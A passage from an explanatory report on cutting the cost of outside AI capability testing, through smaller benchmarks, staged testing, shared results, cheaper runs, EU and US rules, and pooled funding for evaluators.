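The chart is good for estimating how soon at least one developer might have a model with a dangerous ability. To estimate when cheap or downloadable models will have it too, we also need to know how far behind they are. Epoch AI could estimate that lag at six to seven months for cyberattacks only because testers had also measured open-weight models.

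## What would let testers cover more models?

Smaller tests, shared results and cheaper runs would help testers whose main limit is money. They would help METR less, because its main limit is probably staff time.

### Shrinking a question-and-answer test

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with about 14,000 questions on subjects from marketing to mathematics, but a tester doesn't need to ask all of them. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, predicted models' scores on the full exam from 100 questions, with an average error of about two percentage points.

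Their method relies on the full results of models already tested on the exam. It groups questions that the same models tend to get right and picks one question from each group. Each chosen question counts in proportion to the size of its group. If a group contains 280 of the 14,000 questions, the question chosen from it counts for 2% of the estimated score.

The most accurate version also uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates the probability that a model answers a question correctly as:

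> 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − relevance × ability))

Ability can cover several skills, and relevance is how much a question depends on each one. The tester estimates a new model's ability from its 100 answers, predicts how it would do on the other 13,900 questions, and combines those predictions with the actual answers.

The estimate can go wrong when a new model doesn't resemble the old ones. A model that specialises in one field might pass the representative question and fail most of the questions it represents. Newer general models can also be hard to predict. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) found that new models on a version of HELM were harder to predict than randomly chosen ones, whichever method was used to pick the tests. In agent tests, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

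A tester can choose questions using past results from only a few models. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) describes BestRand, a nearly random way of choosing questions, and its main experiments used full results from only five models. Methods that learn from past results improve with more data, but BestRand stayed about as accurate as the best of them even when there were results from hundreds or thousands of models.

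### Testing in stages

A tester can also adjust the number of questions during the test. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) proposed a version of HELM that does this, called Flash-HELM. The tester starts each model with a sample size of 20, estimates its rank, and stops if the model is clearly far from the top, even allowing for the error expected from such a small sample. Otherwise the tester repeats the process with samples of 50, 200 and 1,000 before running the full test.

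The researchers tried this on seven new models. The ranks were close to those from the full test, with up to 200 times less computing. At the largest reduction, a model that cost $10,926 to test in full would cost about $55. But the researchers warn against saving money by dropping whole datasets, because the ranking depends heavily on which datasets the test includes.

Flash-HELM is a good way to give every model a quick first look, but it makes its largest cuts on models that are already cheap to test. GPQA Diamond cost only $16 to run on a small model, so there is little to save. A hundredfold cut would save far more on Humanity's Last Exam, which cost $2,200 to run on Claude Fable 5, but Flash-HELM gives the leading models the full test.

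### Why agent tests shrink less

Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, proposed keeping only the tasks solved in 30% to 70% of past attempts. A task that nearly every agent passes or nearly every agent fails gives little information about which agent is better. The information from a task is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of solving it. This product is 0.25 when p is 50% but less than 0.05 when p is 5%.

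The filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks. Hugging Face describes this as a saving of 2 to 3.5 times. By Ndzomga's figures, the typical bill for testing one agent on six of those benchmarks would fall from about $720 to about $280. The filtered tests ranked agents much as the full tests did, with an average rank correlation of 0.94 and a minimum of 0.87. If the tasks had been chosen at random instead, the correlation could have fallen as low as 0.54.

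Agent benchmarks can't be cut as much because they are already small. Those in Ndzomga's study had between 45 and 307 tasks, so cutting them by the same proportion as MMLU would leave about two tasks at most. Results on one agent task are also a poor predictor of results on another, with an average correlation between two tasks of only 0.03 to 0.30, depending on the benchmark. Past results are less useful for predicting new ones because results depend on the scaffold as well as the model.

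The filter needs full results from at least five to ten agents, and closer to 15 before the choice of tasks becomes stable. It also goes out of date when much stronger models arrive, so the tester then has to run the full benchmark again. And it doesn't work on every benchmark. For example, SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, had only four tasks in the right range.

### Estimating a score instead of a rank

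Ndzomga found that small sets of tasks predicted agents' actual scores much less reliably than their ranks. Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, measured the errors on ten agent benchmarks. The table shows typical errors, in percentage points, when a tester runs only a fifth of the tasks:

| Benchmark | Tasks run | Random choice | Closest to 50% past success | Spread across categories |
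|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 100 of 500 | 3.3 | 12.6 | 1.8 |
| Online Mind2Web | 48 of 240 | 4.8 | 13.6 | 1.7 |
| GAIA | 33 of 164 | 5.9 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| USACO (competitive programming) | 62 of 307 | 4.2 | 12.3 | 13.8 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research) | 9 of 45 | 9.3 | 31.1 | 4.4 |
| τ-bench airline tasks | 10 of 50 | 10.8 | 7.9 | 13.0 |

Choosing only tasks of medium difficulty makes a strong agent look weaker on a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified, because it leaves out many easy tasks the agent would have passed. Ndzomga advises testers to report only rankings from the filtered set, or to correct the scores statistically.

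The category method sorts tasks by features such as subject, length and the software project they come from, then takes one from each category in turn. It needs no past results. For GPT-5.2 Codex on SWE-bench Verified, it cut the cost from $225 to $47, and its score differed from the full score by only 0.8 points. But it did badly on USACO, and no method was best everywhere. Choosing tasks at random is a reasonable default, especially for a new kind of agent. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) makes a similar point, citing earlier work in which simple random sampling held up well on unseen systems.

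### Danger thresholds

Testers can't learn from a ranking alone whether a model is dangerous. The top-ranked of ten models may be harmless, or all ten may be able to carry out a serious cyberattack. The order of two models can also depend on which others are in the comparison. Perlitz and colleagues found that HELM's top two models swapped places depending on whether the comparison included a third, weaker model.

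Ndzomga's filter has a more serious problem here, because it removes the hardest tasks. Suppose a test has 100 hacking tasks, including 20 that no earlier model has solved, and a new model solves five of those 20. The new model would probably come first on both the full test and the filtered one, but the filtered test would not show that it can solve those five tasks. Ndzomga says the method is unsuitable for claims about absolute ability.

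A tester looking for dangerous capabilities could start with the hardest tasks instead, as METR did when it ran Mythos 5 on 38 of them. Six runs of each task at $7 per run would cost about $1,600, compared with about $7,000 for the full suite, although hard tasks may need longer, more expensive runs. If a model failed all 228 runs, the tester could be 95% confident that its average success rate on those tasks was below 1.3% with that scaffold and token budget. If it passed some, as Mythos 5 did, the tester would need to run a fuller evaluation.

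For a benchmark without past results, a language model can help find the hard tasks. When Asgari and colleagues used one to judge difficulty on SWE-bench Verified, agents typically failed 53% of the tasks it picked, compared with 27% of randomly chosen ones.

### Sharing results

Several groups often pay to run the same model on the same benchmark. If four groups each spent $4,400 on one model, three of them could have used the fourth group's results and each tested a different model instead.

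In February 2026 the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, launched Every Eval Ever, a common format and public collection for test results. Each record can include who ran the test, how they accessed the model, which settings they used and what the model scored (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, *Every Eval Ever*, 2026). An optional second file holds the individual prompts, answers and scores. Converters can produce these records from existing logs, including those from Inspect, the platform that METR and Epoch AI use.

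By May 2026 the collection held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning those tests would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting the extra cost of agents and repeated runs.

Old results are useful only if readers know how the tester got them. The model LLaMA 65B scored either 63.7% or 48.8% on MMLU depending on the testing software. Yet 98% of the rows in the collection don't identify the service that ran the model. Some duplication is also worth paying for, because it can catch errors that a group reusing old results would repeat. When Batzner and colleagues reran part of HELM, they found that one model had officially scored zero because the recorded answers were blank. Their own run produced real answers, though the scores were still low.

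Confidential tests are harder to share. A tester with secret tasks could publish the score and settings but withhold the prompts and answers. Other groups could then avoid repeating the test, but they couldn't check the grading or work out which tasks to keep in a smaller version. For an unreleased model, the developer may not let the tester publish even the score, in which case the result can't help anyone else.

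Sharing results doesn't cover models that nobody has tested. Five companies account for 23 of the 24 most frequently tested systems in the collection. Money saved by not repeating tests of those systems would increase coverage only if testers spent it on testing other models.

### Cheaper runs

Testers should use prompt caching before they cut the number of tasks. In the earlier example of 1,000 long runs, caching saved more than Ndzomga's filter would, and it loses no information. Batch discounts help mainly with exam-style tests.

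Testers could also save money by stopping hopeless runs early. In the earlier GPT-5 example, stopping every failed run at $3 instead of $10 would cut the average cost of a run from about $5.65 to about $2.15.

It is hard to tell which runs are hopeless, because some succeed only after using a great many tokens. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether giving a model more tokens still lets it complete harder tasks. It is also developing ways to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones, but considers how accurate these forecasts are an open question.

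Pausing a run is safer than ending it. A tester could give every model a small budget first, save the transcript and the state of the machine, and later resume the runs that matter most. Reloading a 130,000-token transcript into the cache would cost about $1.30 on Claude Fable 5.2.

### Waiting for lower prices

A level of ability can become cheaper to test over time without any particular model becoming cheaper to test. GPT-6.2 Sol is cheaper than GPT-6 Astra and has the same overall score, but its release doesn't help a tester that needs to know what Astra can do.

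*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports that outside checks of leading models' scores already come weeks to months after release. Waiting longer may be fine for a buyer's guide to cheap models, but it is a poor choice for a test of dangerous abilities, because the result could come too late to serve as a warning.

### Grants and public computers

Cash grants for computing, like the one Epoch AI received, could make a large difference to university groups even if they were much smaller.

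Governments could also give testers time on publicly owned computers. That would help most with tests where hardware is a large part of the cost, such as The Well. It would let testers run open-weight models without sending secret tasks to a hosting company, although someone would still have to set up each model. Public computers can't run Claude or GPT models unless the developers hand over the weights, so testers would still need API access to most flagship models.

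### What Europe's code requires

Unlike grants, the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice puts duties on developers, who can follow it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to developers of the most advanced models, and its drafters expected it to cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign the relevant chapter of the code must have independent outside evaluators test their models, unless a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or they can't find a qualified evaluator. After release, they must also give enough outside evaluators adequate access, free of charge, to the most capable versions on the market, unless the model is similarly safe.

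This is the clearest existing commitment to free access, but "adequate" leaves developers a lot of room. Free tokens are of little use if the developer limits traffic so tightly that an evaluation takes weeks. The exemption could also leave many smaller models out of outside testing, since a developer can point to a similar model that has already passed. A developer that can't find an evaluator may also be excused from outside testing, and evaluators are in short supply.

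The Commission can request access to models under its powers to enforce the AI Act, which began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). These powers could help a public tester working for the Commission, but they don't give a university group the right to free tokens.

### What the American bills propose

Campaigners in the United States want outside testing to be compulsory. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies argued in a September letter to Senate leaders that voluntary openness goes only as far as companies allow (ARI, 2026). OpenAI has backed a plan to require outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

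*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress in early December. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. The MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations instead. Congress has passed none of them, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

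These bills would probably deepen testing of flagship models more than they would widen coverage. The original FRONTIER Act, for example, set duties by developer size and focused on a handful of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Giving government evaluators the right to enter a company also wouldn't give outside researchers the right to use its models for free. Hashim and colleagues describe who would do the testing under each bill, but not who would pay for it.

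The White House is moving sooner. Its SI Force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. If many companies hire at once, they could draw scarce staff away from the groups that test models for the public.

### Pooled funding

Testers that get used to free access from developers may build tests they could not afford on their own. The more they rely on that access, the more they stand to lose if a developer withdraws it.

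A legal duty would reduce that risk, since a developer couldn't withdraw access in response to a critical report. If it applied to every developer, it would also stop voluntary credits from skewing the selection towards some companies' models. But developers would still have influence if they could choose which evaluators get access.

A shared fund would separate the payer from the tester more completely. Developers, governments and charities could pay into it, and an independent body could distribute the money to testers, much as the Federation of American Scientists has proposed. If 5 to 15 developers each paid $100,000 a year, the fund would collect $500,000 to $1.5 million a year, enough to buy the tokens for about 70 to 210 flagship evaluations at $7,000 each. Testers could also spend the money on wages or on testing models from companies that paid nothing.

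The fund's managers would then have a lot of influence over which models get tested, and developers might lobby them or threaten to stop paying. Compulsory contributions would deal with the threat but not the lobbying. The managers could limit their own influence by letting testers spend part of the money on any model they liked, and by requiring testers to publish their logs unless the tasks were secret.

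A fund can't buy access to a model before release, so it would work best if developers were also required to provide that access. It also can't quickly increase the number of experienced staff.
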